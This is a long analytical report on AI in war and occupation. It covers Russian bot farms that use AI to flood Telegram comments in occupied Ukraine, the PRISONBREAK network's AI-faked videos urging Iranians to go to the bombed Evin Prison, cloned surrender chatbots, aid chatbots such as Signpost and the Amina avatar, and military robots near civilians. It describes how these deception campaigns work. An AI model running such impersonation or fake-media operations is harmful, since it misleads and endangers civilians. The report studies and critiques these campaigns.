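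dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans* (2025) explains how such a system works. Software watches for new posts and chooses the theme on its list that best fits each one. The bots then publish comments that adapt the theme to the post. Choosing the theme is the hard part. When a channel in the Moldovan town of Comrat posted about rain, all 13 comments came from bots, and they blamed the weather on President Maia Sandu. On another occasion a single account left 2,815 comments under one post about her visit to Italy.

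Heavy posting did not guarantee an audience there either. The Moldovan bots linked to an AI-generated video attacking Sandu in 3,639 comments, but it had only about 1,400 views by mid-September. They were more successful at crowding out other people, which an operator might count as a success if the goal was to stop people from talking to each other. The bots wrote over half of all comments in 16 channels, and one politically neutral channel that had warned its readers about them eventually deleted all its earlier comments.

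Real users sometimes respond. An earlier study, DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024), took 11 comments from one busy account and found 247 exact copies posted by 163 accounts. Many copies drew reactions or written replies from seemingly genuine users. However, the accounts were most active in pro-Russian channels, so much of this audience probably already agreed with them.

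Telegram may now reach fewer residents. The Kyiv Independent's *As Telegram falters, communication with occupied Ukraine is breaking down* reports that Moscow's restrictions had made it unreliable in occupied areas by April 2026. Max, a state-backed app, is gradually replacing it. *In Ukraine’s occupied territories, the Kremlin’s messaging app Max* by Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes how some residents buy a second-hand phone just for Max because they know the security services can read what they write. People who take that precaution are unlikely to treat comments on the app as their neighbours' honest opinions, so Russia's tighter control may be weakening the false majority it created.

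### An hour at Evin Prison

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. During the war, a network of 53 X accounts posed as ordinary Iranians and called for an uprising. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) investigated the network for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and named it PRISONBREAK in *We Say You Want a Revolution*.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University had noticed the first 37 accounts because they posted at the same hours, used the same version of X and shared identical strings of hashtags. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after January 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain. At least 75 percent of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone, and posting volume followed Middle Eastern working hours. These patterns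 suggest that the posts came from staff working at desks. AI made many of the pictures and videos, but nothing in the investigation suggests that an AI agent ran the accounts.

In the first days of the war, the network posted videos of supposed unrest. On 15 June it posted a video of queues at cash machines in which one person's body blurred and lost its shape, a common flaw in AI video. The next day it circulated a BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country, which the BBC confirmed it never published. From 20 June the accounts told people to shout "Death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader, from their balconies at eight each evening. Three accounts posted recordings that they presented as coming from their own neighbourhoods, but other people had put the same recordings online days before.

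On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. Human Rights Watch used satellite images and witness accounts to work out when the strikes happened, and Fittarelli and colleagues matched the network's posts to those times.

| Tehran time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes began |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account reported an explosion at the prison |
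| 12:05 | Another account posted an AI-generated video of a blast at the entrance |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath that the investigators could find appeared on X |
| 12:09 | An account in the network claimed to have heard the explosions, and a linked account posted an AI video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | The strikes ended |
| 12:36 | The network began calling on residents to go to the prison and free the inmates |

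Some of the later posts added that "the area is safe". If the operators knew Israel's plans, they may have known that no more bombs were coming. Their readers could not tell whether the claim was based on such knowledge or was a guess. Even without another strike, a bombed prison has armed guards and may have unexploded bombs. Human rights organisations condemned the strike as a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, and inviting civilians to the site raises separate legal questions.

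Nearly all of the calls had very few views and almost no response from real users. The exception, a post with a second, professionally edited video, received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The investigators concluded that the network had failed to bring people to the prison. Iranian security forces took control of the area that afternoon.

The 12:05 video spread much more widely. Several international news outlets republished it as real, and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted it within about an hour. BBC Persian later identified it as fake.

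Even the higher view counts are hard to interpret, because the operators shared posts in large groups on X, including one with 17,600 members who had joined to exchange follows, and may also have paid for promotion. The investigators could examine 83 of the 163 accounts that had reposted one video from a linked account. They judged that 70 of the 83 were selling engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

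View counts also don't show where the viewers live. Iran has blocked X since 2009, so residents need special software to reach it. The government also cut most of the country off from the global internet on 18 June and had not fully restored access when the prison was struck on 23 June. Many of the people who saw a call to walk to Evin were probably outside Iran.

### Who ran PRISONBREAK

The investigators compared three suspects: the Israeli government or a contractor working for it, the US government, and some other government. They listed ten pieces of evidence and judged whether each one was consistent with each suspect. Fittarelli and colleagues print the full comparison, which comes out as follows:

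| Suspect | Consistent | Could go either way | Inconsistent | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 10 | 0 | 0 | High |
| United States | 3 | 6 | 1 | Medium-high |
| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 | Low |

The totals make the case look more one-sided than it is. Skill with AI tools and good Persian are consistent with all three suspects, so they don't help distinguish between the suspects. Foreknowledge of the strikes and close timing with them count as two pieces of evidence, but both rest largely on when the posts appeared. Sa'ar's repost is weak evidence, because he might have been fooled just as the news outlets were.

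The argument that the operators knew about the strikes beforehand rests mostly on timing. The false video went up 48 minutes after the first strike, while bombs were still falling, and the edited one went up within an hour of the last strike. A team that knew the target could have prepared both in advance. The investigators accept that a skilled group might have made them quickly without any warning, but they think this less likely. Faster video tools make it more plausible than it would have been a few years earlier. Still, such a group would have had to be ready on the right day and to have matched Israel's operations throughout the war.

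The comparison covers only governments. Exiled opposition groups also want the Islamic Republic to fall, and Anthropic has linked one of them, the MEK, to a separate AI-assisted campaign. The same objection about foreknowledge would apply to such a group unless Israel had told it what was coming.

Fittarelli and colleagues consider Israel the most likely source of the network but say they cannot attribute it conclusively. X holds account records that might show who ran it. The investigators sent X their list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when they published.

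### The war of 2026

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 started another war with Iran. The evidence on AI propaganda in this war is thinner than the evidence on Evin, and much of it comes from governments or media with a stake in the conflict.

The clearest American example was overt. According to Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), the White House posted AI-generated videos on social media, some of which combined footage of air strikes with popular visual effects. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with reasons to embarrass Washington, but the White House published the videos under its own name, so viewers knew their source. Critics objected that the videos made light of people's deaths.

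There is more evidence of deception on Iran's side, though not always of AI use. OpenAI uncovered the scheme with invented journalists, and The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* describes its stories as hostile to the United States and Israel. Israel National News' *Iranian online accounts exposed for impersonating Israelis* (2026) says Israel's Diaspora Ministry reported dozens of fake Iranian accounts that posed as Israelis and exaggerated war damage. The ministry belongs to a government at war with Iran, so its account needs outside confirmation. Euronews' *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (2026) covers a similar tactic aimed at Europe. Fake profiles don't require AI, and neither of these last two cases establishes that the operators used it.

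For Israel, the best-documented operation is still PRISONBREAK, which was active as late as October 2025. Any claim that the network, or a successor, worked the same way in 2026 would need new evidence.

AI can also help a government deny a real event. On the first day of the war, American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) opens with that attack and argues that generative AI lets every side cast permanent doubt on documented events. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a government can call real footage fake, and some of its audience will believe it.

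The Evin video could have had the same effect. The strike and the deaths were real, but the most widely shared pictures of the blast were fake. Anyone who wanted to deny the attack could cite BBC Persian's finding that the video was fabricated. Adding fake footage to a true story makes the story easier to dismiss, even for people the operator wants to convince.

Iran's government restricted internet access in the 2026 war too. A blackout limits foreign propaganda because residents who are offline can't see it. People who still get online, with satellite equipment or official permission, are not typical of the population, so their reactions are a poor guide to opinion in the country as a whole. Blackouts also leave the government's own broadcasters with less competition and prevent residents from checking rumours. They can also expose an operation, because an account that claims to be filming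 from a Tehran balcony is suspicious when nearly everyone in the city is offline.

### Keeping people quiet and getting them to act

Both campaigns tried to influence whether people who disliked those in power felt alone. The Telegram bots encouraged that feeling in residents of occupied Ukraine, while PRISONBREAK's balcony videos encouraged Iranians to feel that others shared their dislike of the government.

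The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model explains why company matters so much in a revolt. Suppose ten neighbours all want to shout from their balconies, but each waits until a certain number of others have started. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first shouts, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten are shouting. But if the second neighbour needed two others instead of one, the first would shout alone, even though the other nine people's thresholds were unchanged.

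A false recording might restart the chain by persuading the second neighbour that two people are already shouting. An occupier wants to stop the chain, so its bots try to make each person think fewer others are ready to act. In both cases, a small lie about other people could in theory have a large effect without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

The model also shows why revolt is harder to fake. People in Tehran can open a window at eight in the evening and hear whether their neighbours are shouting. If the street is silent, a video of a noisy one will not persuade them that their neighbours have joined in. In occupied Ukraine, the false majority concerns private opinions, which people cannot check this way. The occupier also needs people only to stay as they are, whereas PRISONBREAK needed Tehran residents to walk towards a bombed prison.

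These campaigns can also do more harm when they succeed than when they fail. A bot that influences no one in Melitopol wastes a few seconds of computing, but if the calls at Evin had worked, the operators might have sent a crowd into gunfire.

Neither study measured whether beliefs changed. OpenMinds and DFRLab counted comments, and the Citizen Lab counted accounts, views and likes. Fear could distort survey answers in either place, as in Afghanistan. In occupied Ukraine, a survey would also have to separate the effect of the bots from the effects of everything else Russia controls, including television, phone networks and the police. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders told The Moscow Times that bots' share of the propaganda effort is difficult to measure because they work alongside human-run accounts and fake news sites.

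The Iranian campaign is easier to judge on one point, because its operators asked people to take a visible action and the crowd did not come. Residents' silence under a post about water in an occupied Ukrainian town is much harder to interpret, because they might have believed the comments, ignored them, or worried about who else was reading.

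## Chatbots that tell people they are talking to a machine

The bots in occupied Ukraine and the accounts that called Iranians to Evin Prison depended on readers taking them for neighbours. A disclosed chatbot doesn't rely on that deception, so nobody can ruin it by revealing its sponsor. Disclosure also removes the objection that the operator is deceiving people about who is speaking. Users still don't know whether the advice is right or who else will see what they type.

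Several of the best-known examples turn out to involve little or no generative AI:

| System | Operator | Where its words come from | What it asks of people | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I Want to Live | Ukraine's prisoner-of-war office, under military intelligence | A questionnaire, then human staff | Identity, and eventually surrender | 52,000 applications and over 400 confirmed surrenders |
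| eVorog | Ukraine's digital ministry | Fixed menus | Identity, and photos and locations of Russian troops | Over 660,000 reports in three years |
| Victoria Shi | Ukraine's foreign ministry | Human scripts with an AI-generated figure | Nothing | No known measure of public trust |
| Signpost | International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation | Human moderators with AI support | Questions, often about personal troubles | Over 20 million users, no error rate in its 2026 announcement |
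| Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla | United Nations University | Generative AI and a library of documents | Questions from aid workers and negotiators | Amina matched 16 of 20 survey answers; nobody scored Abdalla |
| Dialogues in Yemen and Libya | United Nations envoys | Human questions, with software that sorts the replies | Opinions | Little evidence of an effect on negotiations |

As of 2026, there is still no well-documented case of an army using generative AI to answer questions from residents of a town it controls.

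### A way to surrender

Ukraine launched "I Want to Live" in September 2022 for Russian soldiers who want to surrender. Schrijver and Wielders (2026), in *From shadows to screens*, compare it to a marketing funnel. Advertisements and Telegram posts reach a huge audience, some visit a website that explains how to surrender, and a few contact a chatbot or telephone hotline. Staff then use public information to check who the person is, advise them to remove the bot from their device, and set up a private channel.

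The chatbot appears to be a form rather than a language model. A project spokesman told Kyiv Post that even Russians who are still at home can fill in its questionnaire as a "preliminary surrender". According to NZ Herald, soldiers should hide a basic phone before leaving for the front and use it to call the hotline.

By October 2025 the project had reported 52,000 applications and 50 million website visits, 43 million of them from inside Russia. It had confirmed more than 400 surrenders and defections through its channels, fewer than one per hundred applications. Staff told Schrijver and Wielders that the true number was higher. Some applicants may never have reached the front, and some of those who surrendered might have done so anyway. Still, few influence operations have results as concrete as confirmed surrenders.

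Like the leaflets of the 1991 Gulf War, the service offers soldiers a way to surrender that the army behind it can provide. The chatbot does very little of this, and somebody still has to answer the hotline, arrange a meeting point and make sure Ukrainian troops don't shoot.

Disclosure hasn't made the project neutral. Schrijver and Wielders sorted 192 of its Telegram posts from August to November 2024 by main theme. Just over half shamed Russian authorities or stirred up resentment inside the Russian army, while about one in seven promoted the surrender service and its sister project. One post passed on an unconfirmed rumour that Russian soldiers were leaking the positions of Chechen units to Ukraine. The channel also publishes videos of Russian prisoners. Staff say the prisoners volunteer, but viewers can't tell how free they felt to refuse.

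### Reporting a tank

eVorog, whose name means "eEnemy", asks civilians for information about Russian forces. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched it on Telegram in March 2022, and LB.ua's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Telegram chatbot "eVoroh" (the enemy is here)* (2022) sets out the steps. Users prove their identity through Diia, the government's app for public services. They choose between troops and equipment, send a photo or video, give the location and describe what they saw. After a check, the information goes to the armed forces.

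None of this requires a language model, and fixed menus have the advantage that they can't generate an unfounded assurance that it is safe to take a photograph.

The minister in charge, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the service had received more than 660,000 messages from occupied areas over three years, according to TVP World's *Ukraine's 'eEnemy' chatbot vital for gathering intel on Russian troops*. That averages about 600 a day, but he also said use had fallen well below its first-year level, to hundreds of reports a week. According to a later statement in Ukrinform's *Public intelligence*, 674,000 civilians had used the chatbot, but this is probably the number of reports, not people. Neither figure shows how many reports were correct or how many gave the army new information.

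The identity check removes the anonymity that informants have in the information-sharing model from Iraq. Fedorov defends the check as a way to keep Russians from flooding the service with false reports, and he describes the information as "depersonalized". But informants still have to identify themselves, even if their names are removed before an officer reads their reports. If the ministry kept a record linking names to reports and Russia obtained it, Russia would have a list of informants living under its control.

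eVorog has also collected information about other residents. Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports* describes more than 2,000 tips in one month about suspected collaborators, which went to the security service after checks. A false report of a tank wastes a drone flight, while a false report about a neighbour could put an innocent person in prison.

### The phone at the checkpoint

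Officials know that using the chatbot is dangerous. UNN relays their advice that people in occupied areas should take photos only when nobody is around, then delete the messages and photos at once. Civilians who report on troops may also lose some of their legal protection from attack.

Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications warns that no one can guarantee that deleting a Telegram chatbot will remove every trace of it from a phone. Blocking the bot adds its name to a list of blocked accounts, which a soldier at a checkpoint can open in the app's settings. The center advises people not to start a chatbot if its discovery could harm them, and recommends a spare phone and a separate account for those in occupied areas who use one anyway.

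A label that identifies the Ukrainian government as the sponsor is only useful if it's true, and anyone can copy one. The centre has found that Russians mass-produce clones of Ukrainian chatbots, with names that may differ from the originals by a single character. Schrijver and Wielders mention that Russian intelligence services used fake bots and websites that diverted would-be defectors into channels the Russian state controlled.

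In *Russian Intelligence Service-backed Campaigns Impersonate the CIA to Target Ukraine Sympathizers*, the security company Silent Push traces a set of fake websites, including two addresses that imitated "I Want to Live". Another site imitated a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine and sent visitors to a form that asked for their age, citizenship, political views, motives and Telegram name. Silent Push thinks Russian intelligence or a group with similar aims was probably responsible. Its researcher Zach Edwards told Krebs on Security (2025) that he had seen no sign of anyone advertising the sites by email. A Russian activist, Artem Tamoian, had earlier pointed to differences between Google's and Yandex's search results for one of the groups, so some victims may have found the fake service while searching for the real one.

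In these cases the real sponsor is honest, and its enemy uses that honesty to lure people. The enemy also has more reason to copy a service that is better known and more trusted.

Ukraine has tried two defences. The Center for Strategic Communications runs a website where people can enter a chatbot's name and see who created it and how many clones it has. The foreign ministry uses QR codes to authenticate videos of Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson for consular affairs that it introduced in May 2024. Each genuine video of the spokesperson carries a code that leads to the same statement on the ministry's site, according to Ukrinform's *MFA Ukraine presents "digital spokesperson" for consular affairs*. Both defences work only for people who check, and looking up a surrender bot on a monitored phone could be risky.

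Shi isn't a chatbot and doesn't answer questions. Staff write and verify its statements, and AI supplies only the visual part, as the ministry explained in Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024). This removes the risk that a model will make up a policy. But Shi appeared a few days after Ukraine limited consular services for men abroad, and Rubryka reports suspicions that officials wanted an artificial face to deliver unpopular news. Ihor Rozkladai, whom Rubryka interviewed, rejects this because readers don't know who writes the ministry's ordinary posts either. He is right about authorship, but a human spokesperson can be asked follow-up questions. An army that announced a curfew through an avatar would need someone to take complaints.

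### Advice for people on the move

Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service for displaced people, is closer to what a stabilization force might want. Its users ask where to find a doctor, a shelter or legal help. When the committee was testing AI chatbots for Signpost, local organisations vetted the information to keep it current and suited to people in precarious situations, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). If the tools worked, the committee planned to share the technology with other aid organisations for free.

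By July 2026, Signpost had reached more than 20 million users in nearly 30 countries, according to the International Rescue Committee (2026). The organization said AI was supporting human moderators, with much shorter response times. Its announcement, which also appealed for funding, includes no figures for accuracy or safety. If each user asked one question, even a 1 percent error rate would mean bad advice for 200,000 people.

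The harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. A wrong opening time wastes someone's morning, but a wrong answer about which road is open could send a family into shelling. The road may have been safe when the chatbot's source was written. Human review catches some of these errors, but a moderator in another city may not have heard about the shelling either. For questions about routes, a dated notice from a named person or a simple "we don't know" may be safer than a fluent answer.

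A different risk is that a kind tone may lead people to rely on a chatbot emotionally. Under Signpost's quality standards, replies should be "trauma-informed" and include a suitable amount of psychological first aid. One of its model sentences reads, "Your safety and well-being during this challenging time are important". Kindness is better than a cold reply, and it may help a frightened person explain what they need. But someone alone in a camp may start returning to the chatbot for comfort and tell it things they would tell a friend, even if they know it is a machine. None of the operators here has published figures on emotional reliance, so its extent is unknown. An armed force would have an extra reason to worry, because a lonely resident who confides in its chatbot is also giving information to its staff.

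### Amina and Abdalla

In May 2025 the United Nations University, the UN's research institution, demonstrated two talking avatars. Amina played a refugee from Darfur living in Chad's Metche camp. Abdalla played a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many such refugees had fled. Visitors to a website could question either one.

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) explains why aid workers and negotiators might use simulated people. Surveys in a war zone are slow and sometimes too dangerous to attempt. Interpreters make mistakes, and refugees may tell aid workers whatever seems likely to bring help. A realistic simulated refugee could quickly answer aid workers' questions about what refugees need, and a simulated commander would let negotiators practise before meeting a real one.

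The system searched a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then had a language model write a reply in character. Each avatar's collection held several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and a similar amount of literature, religious texts, local news and social media. Albrecht says an "anthropologist agent" gathered and organised the material. An attendee's account, SCTY's *Ask Amina* (2025), disputes that description and says the avatars had no goals, planning or memory, which would mean they were not AI agents.

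The team tested Amina with 20 questions from four surveys it had left out of the collection. A reply counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real respondents. Albrecht reports that Amina got 16 right, or 80 percent, but warns that the sample was small and that the avatar might answer differently if asked again.

The published replies make the score look less impressive. Twelve questions had yes-or-no answers, and the majority answer was yes for ten of them. A program that always said yes would have got ten of the twelve right, while Amina got eight. Amina got all eight of the other questions right, but one of these asked which of four dangers refugees had met on the journey, and it named three. Several questions also overlapped. Two asked in different words whether most of the refugees were women and children, and both times Amina replied that they made up nearly 90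 percent, the survey's own figure. That figure must have come from another source, so leaving out the survey had not kept out its findings.

Amina's mistakes are more useful than its score because they show how it could mislead an agency. It said it had been to school, although 77 percent of the women had no education. It also said it didn't know whether it had received a measles vaccine and that opportunities for vaccination were limited, although 96.4 percent of people were vaccinated. An agency that relied on these replies might have printed leaflets for women who couldn't read them and sent vaccines to a camp where most people had already had them.

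Nobody scored Abdalla's responses. In a practice negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher, it first insisted on military escorts, then accepted monitoring by community representatives and proposed joint inspection teams with neutral observers. Albrecht saw in this the mixture of resistance and cooperation typical of armed groups. The avatar also seems unusually agreeable. When the team had it talk with Amina, Abdalla praised her concern for women and children and said that education could transform futures. In *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a 404 Media reporter asked whether the RSF was committing genocide, and Abdalla described allegations of systematic killings and mass rape, much as a human rights organisation might. A negotiator who practised on it could be badly unprepared for a commander who lies or makes threats.

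### What the critics said, and the reply

The team showed the avatars to aid workers, UN staff and academics at a workshop that month. Grainne O'Hara, formerly director of international protection at the UN refugee agency, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones could speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University said that letting one voice stand in for millions was misrepresentation, not participation. Another participant pointed out that if the avatars reflected aid agencies' own reports, the agencies might just be talking to themselves. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, also worries that avatars might "sanitize or downplay real human suffering".

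Everyone at the workshop knew that Amina was artificial, so disclosure did not address these objections. It protected the users who asked questions, but not the refugees whom Amina claimed to represent, most of whom had probably never heard of the chatbot.

Liselott Hitz, who led the research on the personas, replied that the team had built them quickly with very limited resources, as a demonstration and not a product. Her colleague Eleonore Fournier-Tombs argued that if nobody discussed the idea now, someone else would deploy it without asking. Albrecht argues that such personas should add to contact with real people, not replace it, and that refugee-led organisations from Darfur should have the power to approve or change a persona like Amina. *SAFE AI*, a governance framework for aid organisations, likewise places community engagement in the design stage.

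Albrecht's strongest practical argument is that simulated answers may be better than none where surveys are impossible. But as with simulated townspeople, nobody can check the answers without a survey. Amina also had dozens of studies of the region to draw on, and an avatar for a place that no researcher has visited would have none. Planners who use its answers may not realize that they still have no real data.

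The UN has also used software to hear from real people during wars. In 2020 its envoy for Yemen consulted several hundred Yemenis online, and its mission in Libya later held similar dialogues with up to about a thousand people at a time. A human moderator asks an open question, and participants type their answers and vote on a sample of what others wrote. The software uses those votes to estimate how much of the whole group would support each answer, and it does not pose as a participant. The Israeli-Palestinian dialogues used the same basic approach.

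These dialogues leave out people who have no internet connection or are too afraid to type an honest answer, so the results don't represent the whole country. But participants can say things the organisers didn't expect, whereas Amina could only recombine what others had already written.

### When one office does two jobs

The office behind "I Want to Live" also helps Russian families search for missing soldiers, through a service called "I Want to Find". Families need this help because only the other side may know whether a man is dead or a prisoner. But the same office is trying to weaken the Russian army. During Ukraine's 2024 offensive in Russia's Kursk region, the "I Want to Live" channel asked residents to report where Chechen units were. A mother following the channel for news of her son would have seen that request.

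Information from families can also be used in wartime messaging. *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) reports, citing "I Want to Find", that soldiers under 25 accounted for more than 15 percent of the project's search requests in 2026, up from 8.5 percent in 2024. The figures include no names and may well be accurate, but they are also effective publicity, drawn from requests by relatives trying to find someone.

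Ukraine's digital ministry has a similar overlap in Diia, the app that verifies eVorog's informants and that Ukrainians also use for ordinary government services. The ministry has added a generative assistant that can help them pay traffic fines, and it promises in *Diia.AI on mobile* that personal data stays within Diia's secure systems and out of Google's public Gemini model. People in occupied areas face a more immediate risk than a data leak. If Russian soldiers come to associate Diia with reports on their positions, having the app on a phone could put someone in danger even if they only used it for paperwork.

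Aid organisations could suffer from the same kind of association. If an army launches a chatbot that answers questions about food distribution and also accepts tips about militants, residents may reasonably conclude that any chatbot about food passes information to the army. They may then stop telling Signpost where they are or what they need. Militants may reach the same conclusion and treat people who ask about food as informers.

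Simulated refugees could cross this line too. Albrecht suggests adding personas to a UN system that forecasts displacement, to predict where people about to flee will go. The forecast could help an aid agency send water ahead of them or an armed group intercept them on the road. At the workshop, Matt Dawson, a US Army colonel at Columbia University, thought the personas could help train young officers to negotiate. A library of refugee surveys would also help build the simulated populations that US Special Operations Command wants.

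An army can reduce the confusion by giving its tip line a different name, staff and database from any service that provides aid information, and by letting civilian organisations run the aid information service. Residents would still have to trust the army's claim that the databases are separate.

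## Robots among civilians

A resident who distrusts an army's chatbot can stop using it, but she can't easily avoid a robot that stands between her and the market. It might search her bag, block her way, carry her to a doctor or run over her child. It might also record her face and her phone's signal even if she never speaks to it. In *Politeness Counts*, Inbar and Meyer (2022) call people in her position bystanders, meaning that they don't operate the robot, have little control over it and don't know what it will do next.

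A civilian who meets a military robot can often tell whose it is, so its actions affect her opinion of the force that sent it. She is less likely to know who or what controls it. Wilkins notes in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (2026) that the vast majority of robots on both sides of the war in Ukraine are remote-controlled. Anyone who meets one of these is dealing with a soldier some distance away. An AI agent controlling the same robot would choose its own route and words, and a mistake could injure someone before a supervisor noticed.

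### The charge of cowardice

Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, listed the loss of hearts and minds among the risks of military robots. They start from the principle that an army should fight in a way that leaves lasting peace possible. Even if robots are no more brutal than soldiers, using them to patrol the streets and enforce curfews may make residents less likely to trust the occupying force. Lin and colleagues took this worry from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and added that machines of the time could not provide the diplomacy and human relationships the job requires.

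Machines have since become much better at conversation, which weakens part of the argument. But if a patrol breaks down a shopkeeper's door, a fluent apology may not be enough. He may want to speak to someone who can put it right, or who at least had to come in person.

The political scientist P. W. Singer found that people abroad viewed American robots very differently from the way American officials assumed. In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), he quotes a senior Bush administration official who thought robots played to American strength because "the thing that scares people is our technology". A Lebanese newspaper editor, speaking as a drone flew overhead, called the Israelis and Americans "cowards" for sending machines to fight and concluded that killing a few of their soldiers would be enough to defeat them.

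If fighters share that view, robots that protect some soldiers could encourage attacks on the rest. But Singer disagreed with the editor's logic, and one editor's opinion doesn't show how many Lebanese shared it.

Robots may also be bad at the work that wins civilian support. Sparrow (2010), in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems*, called the Predator drone "precisely the wrong weapon" for Afghanistan, where winning meant helping Afghans govern themselves and live free of poverty and fear. Even an unarmed ground robot has a drawback if it replaces a foot patrol, because soldiers who stay on base, as in Iraq, probably learn less about what residents want.

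### Why a robot might hold its fire

The main argument for robots also concerns risk. A frightened soldier may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car is carrying a bomb. If a robot waits too long, the army may lose only a machine. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whose work Lin and colleagues discuss, suggested that military robots could hold their fire more readily than people because they have no instinct for self-preservation.

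Suppose a driver ignores a signal to stop at a checkpoint, and a soldier there considers his own death four times as bad as killing an innocent driver. He will fire if he thinks the chance of a bomb is above 20 percent. If a robot takes his place, and its operator considers losing it a quarter as bad as killing an innocent driver, the operator should fire only if the chance is above 80 percent. This assumes that nobody is standing near the robot, which is unlikely at a busy checkpoint.

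Lin et al., in *Robots in War*, say robots are free of vengeance, fatigue and low morale. Soldiers don't always set a high standard. In a 2006 survey by the US military's Mental Health Advisory Team, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq said troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents.

An army may not want its robots to hold fire when threatened. Lin and colleagues put the cost of each robot at between $100,000 and millions of dollars, and a robot that never defends itself is easy to capture. But an army that programs its robots to protect themselves gives up some of the restraint that made them attractive. The robots also have to recognise threats, and Sharkey worried that a robot on patrol might treat a child pointing an ice cream cone at it as a threat.

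Robots may also lead an army to use force more often. In *Interview with Peter W. Singer* (2012), Singer argues that robots make it easier to go to war because leaders no longer have to put soldiers in danger. His example is the 2011 campaign in Libya, which reached the 60-day limit US law sets on military operations without approval from Congress. The administration argued that it didn't need approval because American troops were no longer at risk, and 146 drone strikes followed. The same could happen on a smaller scale with patrols in a town. If robots halve the chance of a patrol shooting a civilian, but the army sends out three times as many patrols, it will shoot 50 percent more civilians.

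### Politeness at the door

Inbar and Meyer tested whether people judge a robot guard differently from a human one. They showed 101 Americans pictures of a guard at an office entrance asking people for their bags. Some participants saw a muscular metal humanoid and others saw a man. Each rated 16 scenes on scales from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| Guard's words | Intimidating | Fair | Friendly |
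|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 2.49 | 3.80 | 4.03 |
| "Stop. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 3.44 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| "Hello. Give me your bag for inspection." | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.81 |
| "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." | 4.25 | 2.07 | 1.48 |

The researchers found no significant difference between the robot and the man. The guard's first word seems to have mattered. Participants rated "Hello" followed by an order as slightly fairer than "Stop" followed by a polite request, even though a separate group of 118 people had judged the "Stop" version more polite.

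Politeness also dominated the ratings in an earlier study of 99 people, which used only a robot guard, and in a later study of 213 people, which used 12-second animations. In the animations, the polite guard scored 4.17 for fairness and the rude one 2.31. Participants didn't judge a guard more harshly for being rude to an elderly woman than to a young man, which surprised the researchers.

An army could easily apply this finding by having its robots and soldiers say hello to residents. The studies are much weaker evidence that residents would accept a robot as readily as a soldier. Participants were in no danger because they watched someone else's encounter on a computer, and the guard didn't belong to a foreign army. Each participant saw only one kind of guard, so nobody compared the two directly, and the groups were so small that the studies could have missed a modest difference.

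### Armed robots in a virtual market

HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers* describes a three-year project for the US Air Force's research office in which participants went around a virtual market buying items from 18 vendors. As they shopped, robots with non-lethal weapons approached them and demanded personal belongings. The researchers recorded whether people obeyed, how long they took to decide and how much they trusted the robot.

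The 153 participants in the first year were American, Chinese, Japanese and Israeli, some living in their home countries and some abroad. The second and third years drew on 140 people, none of them Israeli. Old Dominion University, in *ODU Researcher Explores our Trust of Robots*, describes seven cultural groups of 20. The researchers varied the robot's dialogue in the first year, its patrol orders and lethal backup in the second, and its appearance and weapon in the third.

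People generally took longer to decide when the robot was on an offensive patrol or had a lethal weapon in reserve. They also took longer when it carried pepper spray rather than a Taser, yet they reported trusting the robot with pepper spray more. They trusted humanlike robots more than mechanical-looking ones. Americans and Chinese obeyed most often, but Americans reported the most trust. Obedience and trust were somewhat correlated across the project, but a person may also hand over a bag because the robot is armed.

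Trust also seemed to depend on where people lived. *Trust of Simulated Robotic Peacekeepers among Resident and Expatriate Americans*, by Long and colleagues, found that Americans in Japan trusted the robots more than Americans at home did, while Americans in China trusted them less. The paper suggests that people who choose to live abroad may approach trust differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups abroad differed from Americans at home in opposite directions.

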